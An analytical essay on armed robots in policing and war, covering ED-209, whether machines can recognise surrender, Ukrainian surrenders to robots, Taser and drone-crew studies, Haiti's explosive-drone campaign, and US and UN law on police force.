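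RoboCop is a murdered policeman, Alex Murphy, whom OCP has rebuilt as a cyborg. In his review *RoboCop*, the critic Roger Ebert found him more "human" as a machine than he had been as a man. But his humanity doesn't always make him safer. When he tries to kill his murderer in revenge, his programming stops him because it requires him to uphold the law. Ronald Arkin wanted an "ethical governor" to do roughly the same thing. Unlike ED-209, RoboCop has judgement, but OCP can overrule it through a hidden rule that stops him from acting against its executives.

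In the 2014 remake, American law bans military robots from policing at home, so the manufacturer puts an injured detective inside a machine to win the public over. He reacts more slowly than the company's drones, so its scientist changes his software to control his actions in a fight while he believes he is deciding. His case is closer than ED-209's to the worry that operators will approve whatever a machine recommends, because the company can truthfully say there is a person inside.

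### What failed, and what an operator would fix

The 1987 film doesn't explain why ED-209 ignored the dropped pistol. Its cameras may have missed the drop, or its software may have registered it but had no instruction to cancel the attack. Engineers would have to rule out both faults, because a perfect camera is useless if nothing the person does can stop the countdown. ED-209 gave a clear warning and time to obey it, but a warning protects people only if whoever gives it can recognise that they have complied.

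| Fault in the scene | What remote operation adds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The robot doesn't register the dropped pistol | A person watches the video | The person's hands may be out of view, or the picture may be late |
| Nothing Kinney does cancels the attack | The weapon doesn't fire until the operator commands it | Nobody can call back an explosion or a drone that has lost its link |
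| The technicians can't stop the robot | The operator can stop it | The stop command needs a working link |
| The demonstration uses live ammunition | Nothing | Staff may forget to unload or disconnect the weapon |
| The buyer doesn't care whether it works | Nothing | Police may buy a robot that nobody independent has tested |

Remote operation helps most with faults in the robot itself, but it does nothing about careless demonstrations or careless buyers. Police chiefs and the politicians who approve their equipment are responsible for those problems.

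### ED-209 in the real debate

MovieMaker calls the scene "perhaps the single most persuasive argument" against using artificial intelligence in policing. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen discuss the scene in *Moral Machines*, their book on teaching robots right from wrong. The philosopher Robert Sparrow took the title of *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) from the film. It was the first detailed study he knew of on whether autonomous weapons could recognise surrender. *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), an academic collection, has several chapters on such weapons in films and other fiction.

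ED-209 is a misleading comparison for robots like the one in Dallas, because ED-209 decides to fire by itself, whereas a police officer detonated the Dallas charge. The scene also satirises companies. Edward Neumeier, who co-wrote the film, based it on his office daydreams about a robot bursting into a meeting and killing everyone. The robot's designer gave it impractical parts to mock corporate products that put looks before function.

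The scene also makes the technical problem look too easy. Kinney stands in a well-lit room, everyone knows what he is about to do, and he obviously drops the gun. Today's software could probably detect that, and a single test with an unloaded weapon would have exposed the fault. A robot that passed this test could still misread a frightened man behind a sofa who has put down his gun but won't come out. A robot that works as its makers intended but misreads someone is probably more of a danger than one that malfunctions spectacularly.

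### Who is out of combat

Even in war, soldiers may not attack fighters who are out of combat (*hors de combat*). *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* (Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, 2023) sets out the Red Cross's statement of the rule, which protects anyone in the enemy's power, anyone defenceless because of unconsciousness, shipwreck, wounds or sickness, and anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender. People lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. Killing a fighter who has surrendered is a war crime. In policing, a suspect doesn't have to surrender formally to be protected, because officers may use force only against a threat.

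The 1977 treaty that contains the rule protects anyone whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise "in the circumstances", as out of combat. An army therefore probably couldn't excuse an attack just by saying that its robot couldn't detect raised hands. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) adds that attackers must do "everything feasible" to check that a target isn't protected.

But the person surrendering also has to make their surrender clear at a time when the other side can notice and respond. In the 1991 Gulf War, American tanks with plough blades filled in Iraqi trenches and buried soldiers who had tried to surrender. The US government's report on the war said that soldiers can't easily communicate or notice surrender in the middle of a hard-fought battle.

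Having a human make the decision does not guarantee that a surrender will be accepted either. During the later war in Iraq, the crew of an American Apache helicopter reported that two insurgents wanted to surrender. The crew had understood the men's intention, which is difficult to do with software. But a military lawyer advised that the men could not surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed them. Jasutis and colleagues agree with a critic who called this advice "dogmatic and wrong".

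The lawyer's reasoning would be especially dangerous if armies applied it to robots, since most robots can't take prisoners. Sparrow points out that if surrender requires someone there to accept it, nobody could surrender to a robot operating alone.

### Why sensors miss surrender

Surrender has no single agreed signal. Soldiers usually put down their weapons and raise their hands, but a soldier taken by surprise may raise his hands while still carrying a rifle. A tank crew may turn the gun away and climb out. A white flag traditionally means a wish to talk, not surrender. In the Falklands War, some Argentine soldiers at Goose Green raised a white flag, and a British lieutenant and two soldiers went forward to accept what they thought was a surrender. Enemy fire killed all three, apparently because other Argentines were still fighting and may not have known about the flag.

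Sparrow suggests that a robot might identify enemy soldiers by looking for a body-sized patch of heat within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a gun. But a man who has just laid his rifle at his feet would still match that description. To recognise surrender, the robot has to work out what people are doing, as well as whether they are enemy soldiers.

Sparrow was writing in 2015, and software has since become much better at recognising objects and movements. That progress does less to weaken his other argument, which is that recognising surrender means recognising an intention, and people sometimes fake surrender. In Iraq in 2003, fighters pretended to surrender and then killed US Marines, after which American troops became much quicker to shoot. If a robot always held its fire when someone raised their hands, soldiers could raise their hands until it left and then go back to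 fighting.

A robot has one advantage here because nobody dies if it trusts the wrong person. Oleg Fedoryshyn of the Ukrainian robot maker Devdroid told Business Insider (2026) that soldiers faking surrender to a robot could only "destroy some metal, and that's all". The robot can therefore wait for a clearer signal in situations where a soldier might feel forced to shoot. This gives some support to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), which answers critics who say autonomous weapons can't recognise surrender. The paper accepts that the weapons have limitations but presents them as a step towards less brutal wars. However, a robot would have to be programmed to wait, and an army in a hurry might not want that.

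Sparrow describes three standards that software might have to meet in recognising surrender: doing as well as soldiers actually do, including careless ones; doing as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort to check; or being almost perfect. Someone who only wants fewer deaths should accept the lowest standard, because any improvement on real soldiers would save lives. Matching a careful soldier seems a fairer minimum, since a person who surrenders to a machine deserves no less care than one who surrenders to a soldier.

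He also considers ways to avoid the problem. Requiring human permission for every attack would help, but the weapon could not then work without a radio link or react faster than a person. Soldiers could carry radio beacons that signal surrender, but insurgents probably wouldn't have them, and a soldier who lost his beacon might be unable to surrender. Limiting the weapons to targets such as submarines is more promising, because submarines surrender in ways that a machine could recognise, but this would rule out robots that target infantry.

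How much a weapon needs to recognise by itself also depends on how long it operates alone. Sparrow thinks that if a ship surrenders after someone has fired a torpedo at it, the ship's destruction is a tragedy but not a crime. He says such a weapon is on a "tight leash", while one that searches a wide area for its own targets is on a "long leash". By this reasoning, a weapon needs to recognise surrender mainly when it is on a long leash.

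### Surrendering to robots in Ukraine

People have surrendered to remotely operated machines since at least 1991, when Iraqi soldiers on an island near Kuwait City signalled to a low-flying American drone. Ukraine now has a procedure for this. A Russian soldier contacts a hotline, receives coordinates, goes there and raises his hands when he sees a drone. The operator moves the drone up and down to accept his surrender, then flies it slowly towards Ukrainian soldiers while he follows. If he loses sight of it, he has to wait for another.

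This avoids most of the difficulties Sparrow describes, because both sides know the signals in advance and a person is watching. The drone's movement also shows the soldier that someone has understood him, a sign Kinney never received.

Surrenders to ground robots are newer and less orderly. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade attacked a Russian position in the Kharkiv region with drones and ground robots carrying explosives. According to the brigade's account in Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won't* (2026), the Russians gave up to avoid being blown up as another robot approached their ruined dugout. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that a robot broadcast a demand to surrender or die, and that 17 men came out with their hands up. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (2025) repeated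 the brigade's claim that it used no infantry, but Ukrainian soldiers took the Russians prisoner after drones led them away.

In January 2026, three Russian soldiers took off their gear and lay down beside an armed Devdroid robot. Euromaidan Press' *For first time in history, Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* (2026) calls the robot autonomous. The Lowy Institute describes it as remotely piloted, which is much more likely given how Ukraine uses its other armed ground robots. Fedoryshyn suspected that Ukrainian soldiers were also nearby. In another case, Russians heard a machine gun and surrendered without knowing it was on a robot, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (2026).

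Kottasová and Vlasova (2026) report the largest claim, made this autumn, in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*. Ukraine says it dropped robots with heavy guns more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines and controlled them from distant command centres. CNN could not verify the claim. Some of the prisoners said they had been eating bark and grass, so hunger may have done as much as the robots to make them give up.

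These cases are fairly good evidence that an operator can recognise and accept surrender through a robot, but they are no evidence that software can. Almost all the accounts come from Ukraine's army and the companies that supply it, which have little reason to publish a video of a robot firing at someone with raised hands, so outsiders cannot tell how often a surrender fails.

### Toy guns and false alarms

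Police also have to decide whether someone is dangerous. Colledanchise (2021), in *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots*, imagines officers sending a drone into an abandoned building after a report of trespassers. The drone detects a woman firing a rifle at a man and fires a Taser at her, but the two are playing airsoft, a game with replica guns. A better camera wouldn't have prevented the mistake, because she really was shooting at him. Human officers make this mistake too; three in Sweden shot dead a disabled man who was carrying a toy gun.

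Software that scans large numbers of people has another problem, because nearly all of them are harmless. Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 is armed, and that a detector is 99% accurate both ways. It flags 99% of armed people and correctly clears 99% of unarmed people. If it scans 100,000 people:

- 100 are armed, and the detector flags 99 of them.
- 99,900 are unarmed, and the detector wrongly flags 999 of them.

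Share of alarms that are correct = 99 ÷ (99 + 999) = 9%

About ten in eleven alarms would flag an unarmed person. This may be acceptable if an alarm only makes someone look at the video, as when a school's software mistook a bag of chips for a gun, but it would be terrible if a robot gave an electric shock to everyone it flagged.

The calculation changes once police have confirmed that a particular person is armed. In Dallas, police knew without software that Micah Johnson had a rifle. The detector is then needed to show whether the suspect has put the weapon down. Suppose 1,000 armed suspects hear a warning to disarm and half of them obey. With the same accuracy, the detector flags 495 of the 500 who are still armed and 5 of the 500 who are not. 99% of its alarms are correct, but the five false alarms are all for people who obeyed the warning.

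An operator or a program can also make this worse by classifying a suspect as armed and not checking again. Someone has to check immediately before using force, and the suspect has to know that they can still surrender. Johnson thought the robot was only bringing him a phone, so he had no reason to raise his hands to it.

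## Whether distance makes force rarer or more common

Supporters of police robots expect them to make force rarer, because an operator who is in no danger can wait and has less reason to panic. Critics expect them to make it more common, because a safe operator risks little by using force and may find it easier to hurt someone seen only on a screen.

Both sides could be right, because the total amount of force depends on how many standoffs police enter as well as how often they use force in them. To take an invented example, suppose officers enter 100 standoffs a year and use force in 40 of them. With robots they stay calmer and use force in only 20% of standoffs, but they also send robots into places they would once have left alone, so they now enter 300. They would then use force 60 times a year, 50% more than before, even though each standoff was half as likely to involve force. A robot's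 record in individual standoffs therefore isn't enough to show whether it reduces force overall.

Armed police robots are too rare for anyone to have measured directly whether distance makes force more or less common. The best evidence comes from laboratory experiments, Tasers, military drone crews and a campaign of drone strikes in Haiti.

### Experiments on harming someone at a distance

In the most direct experiment, reported in *Technologically facilitated remoteness increases killing behavior* (2017), Rutchick and colleagues asked people to operate a machine that they believed killed insects. People who operated it from elsewhere over a video link tried to kill more insects than people in the same room as the machine.

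This is some evidence of detachment, but killing an insect is very different from shooting a person. The experiment also couldn't test the main reason to expect restraint from a safe operator, which is that they have less to fear. The insects threatened nobody, so the people in the room had no more reason to be afraid than the people watching by video.

In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the early 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give a man, who was an actor, what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. When the man was in another room and they could only hear him pounding on the wall, 65% continued to the maximum shock. The figure was 40% when he sat in the same room and 30% when they had to press his hand onto the shock plate. Hearing his voice through the wall made almost no difference, which suggests that a robot's microphone may not make its operator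 more careful. However, each version had only 40 volunteers, and some critics doubt that all of them believed the shocks were real.

More recent experiments suggest that a poor picture can also matter. Nautilus' *How We're Becoming Bigger Jerks Online* describes three that used the Dictator Game, in which one player divides some money and the other has no say. Players kept more for themselves when the other person's face was blurred, including in one experiment held over a live video call. A robot's camera can blur a face too, but people who are more selfish with money won't necessarily be quicker to use force.

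### What happened when police got Tasers

Tasers changed police work in a similar but smaller way. They let an officer stop someone from several metres away, without wrestling them or firing a gun. Because departments issued Tasers on known dates, researchers can compare what happened before and after.

Ba and Grogger studied Chicago in *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (2018). In March 2010 the city's police began giving Tasers to patrol officers, after mostly restricting them to sergeants. At first, officers used Tasers much more and other kinds of force only slightly less. After the department retrained officers, they more often used Tasers in place of other kinds of force. Fewer officers got hurt, but Ba and Grogger found no change in injuries to suspects and no evidence that police fired their guns less.

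That last result is evidence against the promise some companies make that a Taser drone will replace shootings. But police shootings are rare, so a study of one city could miss a small drop in them.

Early results in California were worse. *Relation of Taser Deployment to Increase in In-Custody Sudden Deaths* (Lee and colleagues, 2009) covers 50 cities there. In the first full year after police got Tasers, sudden deaths in custody were 6.4 times as common as before, and deaths from police gunfire were 2.3 times as common. Both later fell to about their earlier levels. The study had no comparison cities without Tasers, so something else may have caused part of the rise.

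The strongest evidence of an increase in force comes from a randomised trial with the City of London Police, reported in *The "Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect"* (Ariel and colleagues, 2019). For a year, Ariel and colleagues chose at random which shifts would include an officer with a Taser. Police used force 48% more often on those shifts, although they hardly ever fired the Taser. Ariel and colleagues suspected that the sight of the weapon made people more aggressive. An armed robot might also make people more aggressive, or might frighten them into giving up. The trial covered one small police force whose officers don't normally carry guns, so the effect could be quite different in the United States.

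Tasers still appear to reduce injuries when single incidents are compared. *The Effect of Less-Lethal Weapons on Injuries in Police Use-of-Force Events* (MacDonald, Kaminski and Smith, 2009) examined more than 24,000 uses of force by 12 American police agencies. Suspects were much less likely to be hurt when officers used a Taser or pepper spray than when they used their hands. This is compatible with the results from London and Chicago, because a weapon can do less harm each time it is used and still lead police to use force more often.

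I would expect the same of less-lethal robots, at least at first.

 Chicago's retraining suggests that a department can limit the increase if it teaches officers to use the new weapon in place of other force.

### Distress among drone crews

Some military drone crews find killing hard even from far away, so distance doesn't simply make it feel unreal. Chappelle and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators for *An Analysis of Post-Traumatic Stress Symptoms in United States Air Force Drone Operators*, and 4.3% reported serious symptoms of post-traumatic stress. That is lower than the usual estimates for soldiers returning from a war zone, but these operators had mostly worked from bases far from the fighting.

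Otto and Webber (2013) compared the medical records of Air Force drone pilots with those of pilots of crewed aircraft. They found similar rates of mental health problems in the two groups after adjusting for differences such as age and earlier deployments.

These findings count against the idea that killing people from behind a screen feels like playing a video game. But they don't show that crews kill less often than they would at close range. A crew member can fire readily under orders and suffer for it afterwards, and some of the crews' stress comes from long hours and night shifts.

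Crews of large military drones may watch one person for days and then see the bodies. The pilot of a small explosive drone may see the target for only a few seconds before the blast destroys the camera. The distress of Air Force drone crews is therefore weak evidence about how pilots of these smaller drones feel.

### Haiti's explosive drones

The largest known campaign of remote force against criminals is in Haiti, where gangs control about 90% of the capital, Port-au-Prince. Since March 1, 2025, a task force set up by the prime minister, Alix Didier Fils-Aimé, has attacked the gangs with small drones carrying explosives. AP reports that the task force consists of some police units and private contractors, and that the national police do not oversee it.

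The contractors work for Vectus Global, the company of Erik Prince, who used to run the security firm Blackwater. The US ambassador confirmed that Vectus had a contract to supply drones and "experienced fighters", according to JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says*.

The task force flies first-person-view drones similar to those used in Ukraine, according to Il Post's *Come funziona la campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang* (2026). It has nearly 200 contractors, and a source told the newspaper that they spend most of their time in a hotel in central Port-au-Prince, near streets that gangs held until about a month earlier. The drones let them attack nearby targets without facing gunfire.

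The explosives still endanger the people handling them. El Salvador's troops, who arrived in late October 2026, also use explosive drones, and three of the soldiers died in an accident with one of their own drones. An earlier accident at a Haitian police base killed two officers, according to Reuters' *Hundreds killed in Haiti drone strikes including 60 civilians* (2026).

### Counting the dead

Human Rights Watch counted 141 drone operations in Haiti between March 1, 2025, and January 21, 2026, which killed at least 1,243 people and injured 738. The dead included 17 children and 43 adults who were reportedly not gang members. According to a Human Rights Watch map (2026), the count relies on attacks reported by organisations working there, so it depends on how well they could investigate in areas that gangs control.

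A senior researcher at the group said it couldn't verify whether the other 1,183 people were gang members, according to Ross (2026) in *Most Victims of Haiti’s Drone Strikes are Innocent Civilians*. Any of them may have been a gang member or a bystander, so this evidence doesn't establish the title's claim that most victims were innocent civilians.

Attacks in the campaign also became more than twice as frequent. Human Rights Watch counted 29 from August to October 2025 and 57 from November to late January, a period about ten days shorter. Critics of remote force would predict this increase, but a government losing a city might also have stepped up its attacks with any weapon that seemed to work.

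Human Rights Watch also analysed seven videos of strikes and traced four of them to Port-au-Prince. The videos show drones attacking vehicles and people, some of whom were armed but none of whom seemed to pose an imminent threat to life. The pilots were in no danger and had time to wait, but in these videos they still attacked. Seven videos are a small sample, though, and people may be more likely to share footage of a shocking strike than of an ordinary one.

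The best-known attack took place on September 20, 2025, in Simon Pelé, a poor, gang-controlled neighbourhood, as the gang's leader was preparing to hand out gifts to children. AP, citing a Human Rights Watch report, put the death toll at nine, including three children. A study quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61* (2026) puts it at 15 civilians, eight of them children, and dates the strike to September 23.

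The Simon Pelé attack looks like a clear case of detachment, but there are other possible explanations. The pilot may not have seen the children through a narrow camera view, or may have seen them and had orders to attack the leader regardless. A better camera might have prevented the mistake in the first case, while in the second the commander would be as responsible as the pilot.

### The government's case

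Fils-Aimé has promised that gangs and their supporters will be "hunted down, one by one". His government can argue that police couldn't simply arrest people in districts where gangs have rifles, barricades and hundreds of members, and that gangs were killing residents there anyway.

Some evidence suggests that the campaign helped. The study in Small Wars Journal found that drones forced gang leaders to keep moving and made it harder for gangs to attack in daylight. A cleric who has lived in Haiti for many years nodded with resignation when asked whether drones also did some good. He told Il Post that they had helped police capture a strategic checkpoint in the mountains south of the capital.

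The *Quarterly Report on the Human Rights Situation in Haiti* (2026) from BINUH, the UN's office in the country, says that gangs withdrew from several neighbourhoods in early 2026 and that the number of people they killed or injured there fell sharply. It attributes this to security operations in general, so it is unclear how much the drones contributed.

The gains have been fragile. By March 2026 the campaign had not killed or captured any major gang leader, according to the same study. Leaders had dug shelters and surrounded themselves with civilians, which makes later strikes more dangerous to bystanders. Global Issues' *Haiti* (2026) reports that between July and September, gang members gradually returned to two neighbourhoods they had lost.

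The total number of killings also didn't fall during the first year of strikes. BINUH's figures add up to 5,626 people killed in Haiti's violence in 2024, before the drones, and 5,936 between April 2025 and March 2026. The violence might have been even worse without the drones, but these figures can't show that.

### Drones compared with ground operations

BINUH's report for January to March 2026 allows a rare comparison between remote force and force at close range. It gives totals for all security operations and separate figures for ground operations, so the difference between them is the toll from drones.

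| January to March 2026 | Ground operations | Drone operations |
|---|---|---|
| Killed | 626 | 523 |
| Injured | 304 | 150 |
| Share of casualties who died | 67% | 78% |
| Casualties not associated with gangs | 319 | 69 |
| Their share of all casualties | 34% | 10% |

On these figures, drones were more likely to kill the people they hit but much less likely to hit people outside the gangs. This supports the argument that an operator who is out of danger can choose targets more carefully. A police officer under fire in a crowded street may shoot back without knowing who is behind the gunman, and stray bullets hit many residents in their homes.

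The difference depends on who counts as a gang member. Ross quotes the journalist Jake Johnston as saying that being "associated with gangs" may mean as little as living in a neighbourhood that a gang runs. People outside gangs would make up the same share of drone casualties as of ground casualties if BINUH had wrongly classified about 27% of the drone casualties it counted as gang members, and had made no such errors for ground operations. That is a large error, but it is possible because nobody can safely investigate most strikes.

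Even if the figures are right, they don't show that drones reduced total force. Police went door to door with drone support, so the strikes seem to have added to ground operations more than they replaced them. Drones also let the task force attack places that police couldn't easily enter. In both respects, Haiti resembles the invented example of a robot that makes each encounter safer but leads to many more of them.

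Force has since declined. Security operations killed 1,149 people in the first three months of 2026 but 514 between July and September, according to Xinhua's *UN documents 4,595 deaths from armed violence in Haiti* (2026). BINUH's *Haiti* (2026) reports that drones killed or injured 69 people outside the gangs in the first quarter and nine, including six children, in the second. For the third quarter, Global Issues reports at least four people killed and ten injured in drone attacks, probably also people outside the gangs. Il Post attributes a recent slowdown in strikes to gangs leaving the central districts that the task force attacked most. Making force easier to use therefore doesn't always lead to more of it, at least when there are fewer targets.

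### Distance or weak oversight

Haiti's gangs hold territory and fight with military rifles. Few police forces face anything similar, and these differences from an American city could matter more than the drones. Even so, the UN's human rights office judges the strikes by law-enforcement rules, under which police should try to arrest people.

Oversight is also weak. When it reported on early 2026, BINUH had received no information that the authorities had investigated any of the deaths and injuries from security operations, including those of children. Amnesty International's *Haiti* called on the government to clarify who operates the drones and under what legal framework. Pilots who expect no investigation have little reason to limit their use of force, however near or far they are from the target.

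Haitian police also kill unlawfully at close range. BINUH recorded 40 alleged executions or attempted executions by police in the first quarter of 2026, some of them in victims' homes. It recorded 14 in the second quarter and 44 in the third. Ross quotes a masked officer who said of gang-held neighbourhoods, "we don't need to see if they're armed or not". An officer with that attitude can stop seeing residents as people even without a screen between them.

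So weak oversight probably explains more of the killing in Haiti than distance does. The Dallas case also supports this, because American police have had robots that could carry explosives in the ten years since and apparently haven't killed anyone else with one. But the two causes can also work together. Without drones, a government that didn't care much about oversight would have had to risk many more of its own officers to attack the same places, and might have attacked less often.

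### What data would settle it

Police departments mostly record their uses of force. To find out whether robots make force rarer, they would also have to record the standoffs that end without force and the interventions they would not have made without a robot. Several departments could then give armed robots to some of their tactical teams, chosen at random, and compare all the force that teams with and without robots used over a few years. Serious injuries and deaths are rare, so a single department would probably have too few to compare.

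Such a trial would put armed robots on the street before anyone knew whether they were safe. Departments could start more safely by using old records to compare similar standoffs from before and after they bought equipment for firing tear gas from robots.

Researchers could separate the effect of safety from the effect of the screen without using real weapons. They could put officers through the same staged standoff in four ways:

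| | Officer sees the suspect directly | Officer sees the suspect on a screen |
|---|---|---|
| Officer can get hurt | In the room, facing paint rounds | At a distance, with a mild shock if the suspect hits the robot |
| Officer is safe | In the room, behind a strong window | At a distance, with no shock |

If the officers behind the window used less force than those facing paint rounds, safety would be making them more patient. If the officers who were safe at a distance used more force than those behind the window, the screen would be making them less careful. A police department could then try to reduce the harm from the screen while keeping officers safe, for example by showing them the suspect's face more clearly.

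The most useful evidence on Haiti would be the task force's video of each flight and the pilots' orders. These records could show how often pilots called off an attack because children were nearby, and whether the pilot at Simon Pelé saw any. Investigators would also need to identify the dead independently, because the comparison with ground operations depends on who was killed.

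## What the law asks when the operator is in no danger

Police officers who shoot someone usually say they feared for their lives, but a robot's operator at a safe distance can't. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, argues in *Policing Police Robots* (2016) that this unsettles American law on police force, which courts have built around officers who are frightened and have to act fast. Courts often accept an officer's fear even when it was mistaken. After the Dallas killing, Joh wondered what "objectively reasonable" robotic force would look like, according to Stanford CIS's *Dallas Police's 'Bomb Robot' Raises Sticky Questions*.

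Police may use force to protect other people as well as themselves, so an operator in a safe room may stop a gunman who is shooting at a crowd. Force is harder to justify if the suspect threatens only the robot, or if officers are in danger only because they chose to stay close.

### Three Supreme Court decisions

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable seizures, and the Supreme Court counts shooting a suspect as a seizure. In 1974 a Memphis police officer killed Edward Garner, an unarmed 15-year-old who was climbing a fence while fleeing a burglary. Tennessee law allowed the shooting, but in *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) the Court ruled that officers may not kill a suspect merely to stop him from escaping. They need good reason to believe that he poses a threat of serious physical harm "either to the officer or to others", and they should warn him first if they can.

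*Graham v. Connor* (1989) applies to all force that police use during a stop or arrest. Dethorne Graham, who had diabetes, hurried into a shop for orange juice and hurried out again when he saw the queue. An officer found this suspicious and stopped the car he was in. Other officers handcuffed Graham and ignored his explanation, and he suffered a broken foot. The Court told judges to decide whether force was objectively reasonable by considering how serious the suspected crime was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat to officers or others, and whether he was resisting or running away. Judges should take the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight, and allow for "split-second judgments".

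Because a robot's operator isn't on the scene, a court would probably ask what a reasonable officer would have made of the same video. That test would excuse many honest mistakes, but the court could also ask whether a reasonable officer would have used force at all with such a poor picture. The allowance for split-second judgements should count for little if police have had hours to decide. But an operator who sees a man raise a gun at a hostage has no more time than an officer in the room would.

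The US Supreme Court decided in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) how far back judges should look when they assess a police officer's use of force. In 2016 a Texas officer, Roberto Felix, stopped Ashtian Barnes near Houston over unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive away, Felix jumped onto the doorsill of the moving car. Two seconds later he fired into the car without being able to see inside, and Barnes died. The lower courts considered only those two seconds, in which Felix could reasonably have feared for his life, and found the shooting lawful.

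The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this method. Judges must consider all the relevant events leading up to the shot, such as the reason for the stop, any warnings, and what each person had done. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether Felix had acted reasonably.

Considering what happened before police used force can help either side. In an earlier case, the Court accepted that police could shoot a driver whose car had almost stopped, partly because he had just led them on a dangerous chase at over 100 miles an hour. If police used force through a robot, judges could consider why officers sent it in, what the operator said through its speaker, and whether anyone was in danger before it arrived.

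But the Court did not decide whether it counts against an officer to have created the danger, as Felix arguably did by jumping onto the car. The same question could arise if police drove an armed robot up to a frightened man and he fired at it, endangering people in the next room. If courts ignored the provocation, a department could create a threat and then use it to justify force.

### Dallas, and a man who shoots only at the robot

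The Dallas killing would probably pass the tests in all three cases. Micah Johnson had murdered five people, was still shooting at police and had refused to surrender. Officers were about 30 feet from him, so the killing isn't a pure example of force used by people in no danger.

The police's case is weakest on the warning, because they told Johnson that the robot was bringing him a phone. A court would probably accept that the police couldn't safely warn him about the bomb, since he might have shot the robot or charged at the officers. After hours of negotiation, he also knew that police might kill him.

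Suppose a burglary suspect is alone in an empty warehouse with thick walls. The officers outside are behind armoured vehicles. They send in a robot, and he shoots at it.

| Question for the court | Dallas | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the suspected crime? | Five murders | Burglary, then damage to a police robot |
| Was anyone in immediate danger? | Yes, the officers nearby | No |
| Was the suspect resisting? | Yes | Yes |
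| Did police warn him? | They negotiated for hours but hid the bomb | They could do so through the robot |
| Could police have waited? | Disputed | Yes |
| Would killing him be lawful? | Probably | Probably not |

Isaacs and colleagues think shooting at a robot "hardly justifies" force, even though shooting at an officer may. Joh reaches a similar conclusion if the law treats robots as mere property, because the law puts life above property. But she notes that courts might eventually treat robots as something between property and a person, as some people already want cruelty laws to do.

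The man's shots are still evidence that he has a working gun and is willing to fire it, so officers would have more reason to shoot if he walked out towards them with the gun raised. While he is alone behind thick walls, the shots are a reason to watch the door and keep people away from it, but they don't make him an immediate threat.

Whether a robot may use less-lethal force to protect itself is harder to decide. Joh suggests that it might use proportionate non-lethal force to avoid destruction, perhaps with a person authorising it. Police could arrest a man for smashing a robot with a bat, and they may use some force to make an arrest. But Joh reports that at least 48 people died in 2015 in incidents where American police used Tasers. Using a Taser on the man would put his life at a small risk to save a machine that police could often just drive away.

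### The same test or a stricter one

Not everyone finds Joh's puzzle troubling. Scherer (2016) argues in *On Robot-delivered Bombs* that a department should apply the same lethal force policy whether an officer uses force in person or remotely. After the Dallas killing, the ACLU wrote that it generally makes no legal difference whether police use a robot, a gun or a fist. But it thought a weapon might be unconstitutional in itself if it caused shocking suffering or was likely to hit bystanders, and gave chemical weapons as an example.

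The ACLU described the constitutional test as requiring an imminent threat and the use of force only as a "reasonable last resort". That is somewhat stricter than the test American courts usually apply, which requires officers to choose a reasonable option, but not necessarily the least harmful one. The argument that the Dallas police should have waited longer is therefore stronger morally than legally.

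Isaacs and colleagues want much stricter rules for robots than for officers. They argue that rules protecting the public from police should usually apply to robots too. For example, police should still need a warrant to search someone's home with a robot, because the search is just as intrusive. But rules that give police extra freedom because their work is dangerous often make no sense for a robot. Officers may pat down a suspect they have stopped in case he has a weapon, but a robot doesn't need that protection.

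If lawmakers allow robots to use force at all, Isaacs and colleagues suggest these conditions:

- Operators have a strong duty to calm the situation down first.
- Police use the robot's force only where it replaces lethal force with something less dangerous.
- The weapon stays locked until a supervisor approves its use.
- Someone independent reviews every use of force and publishes the findings.

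The second condition would have ruled out the Dallas bomb.

Scherer and Isaacs disagree less than they seem to. Under the same legal test, an operator should already have fewer grounds for force than an officer at the scene, because the operator is not in danger. But judges might apply the test loosely, out of habit, and excuse force as if the operator had feared for his own safety. A written rule that an operator may never use force merely to protect the robot would prevent this without stopping police from saving anyone.

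### The United Nations standards

International standards allow police to kill in fewer situations. The UN's 1990 Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials permit the intentional lethal use of firearms only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". The principles aren't a treaty, and American judges rarely rely on them, but human rights courts often do. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns called for a concerted effort to bring national laws on police use of force into line with the international standards.

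UN Human Rights guidance on less-lethal weapons, which is based partly on the Basic Principles, says force is necessary only if police have no reasonable alternative at that moment. An officer two metres from a man with a knife may have none, but a robot's operator can usually back the robot out, shut the door and keep talking. Force should therefore be necessary less often when police use a robot, and an operator who fires as quickly as a threatened officer would is probably breaking this rule.

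Force also has to be proportionate to the threat. Police may not use force likely to cause moderate or severe injury just to make someone obey an order if he is only passively resisting. In Lubbock, Texas, police gassed a man and then pinned him under a heavy robot. Pinning him might have been proportionate if he was still trying to escape or reach a weapon, but it would be much harder to defend if he was lying still and ignoring an order to show his hands.

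The Basic Principles require officers to identify themselves and warn people before shooting, with enough time for them to obey. Officers may skip the warning if it would put them at undue risk, put someone else in serious danger, or clearly be pointless. A robot's operator is in no danger himself, so he can't use that as a reason and should skip the warning less often. He also has to make sure the person can hear the warning and knows it comes from the police, since a robot may have no uniform or badge the person recognises.

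Police must get medical help to anyone they injure as early as possible, including suspects, and tell the medics what weapon they used. Robots make this difficult because police are most likely to send one into a room too dangerous for officers, and it will often be too dangerous for medics as well. A department could reduce the delay by keeping medics nearby and using the robot to check for weapons or move them out of reach. If the department can't get help to the person quickly, that is a reason to wait before using force.

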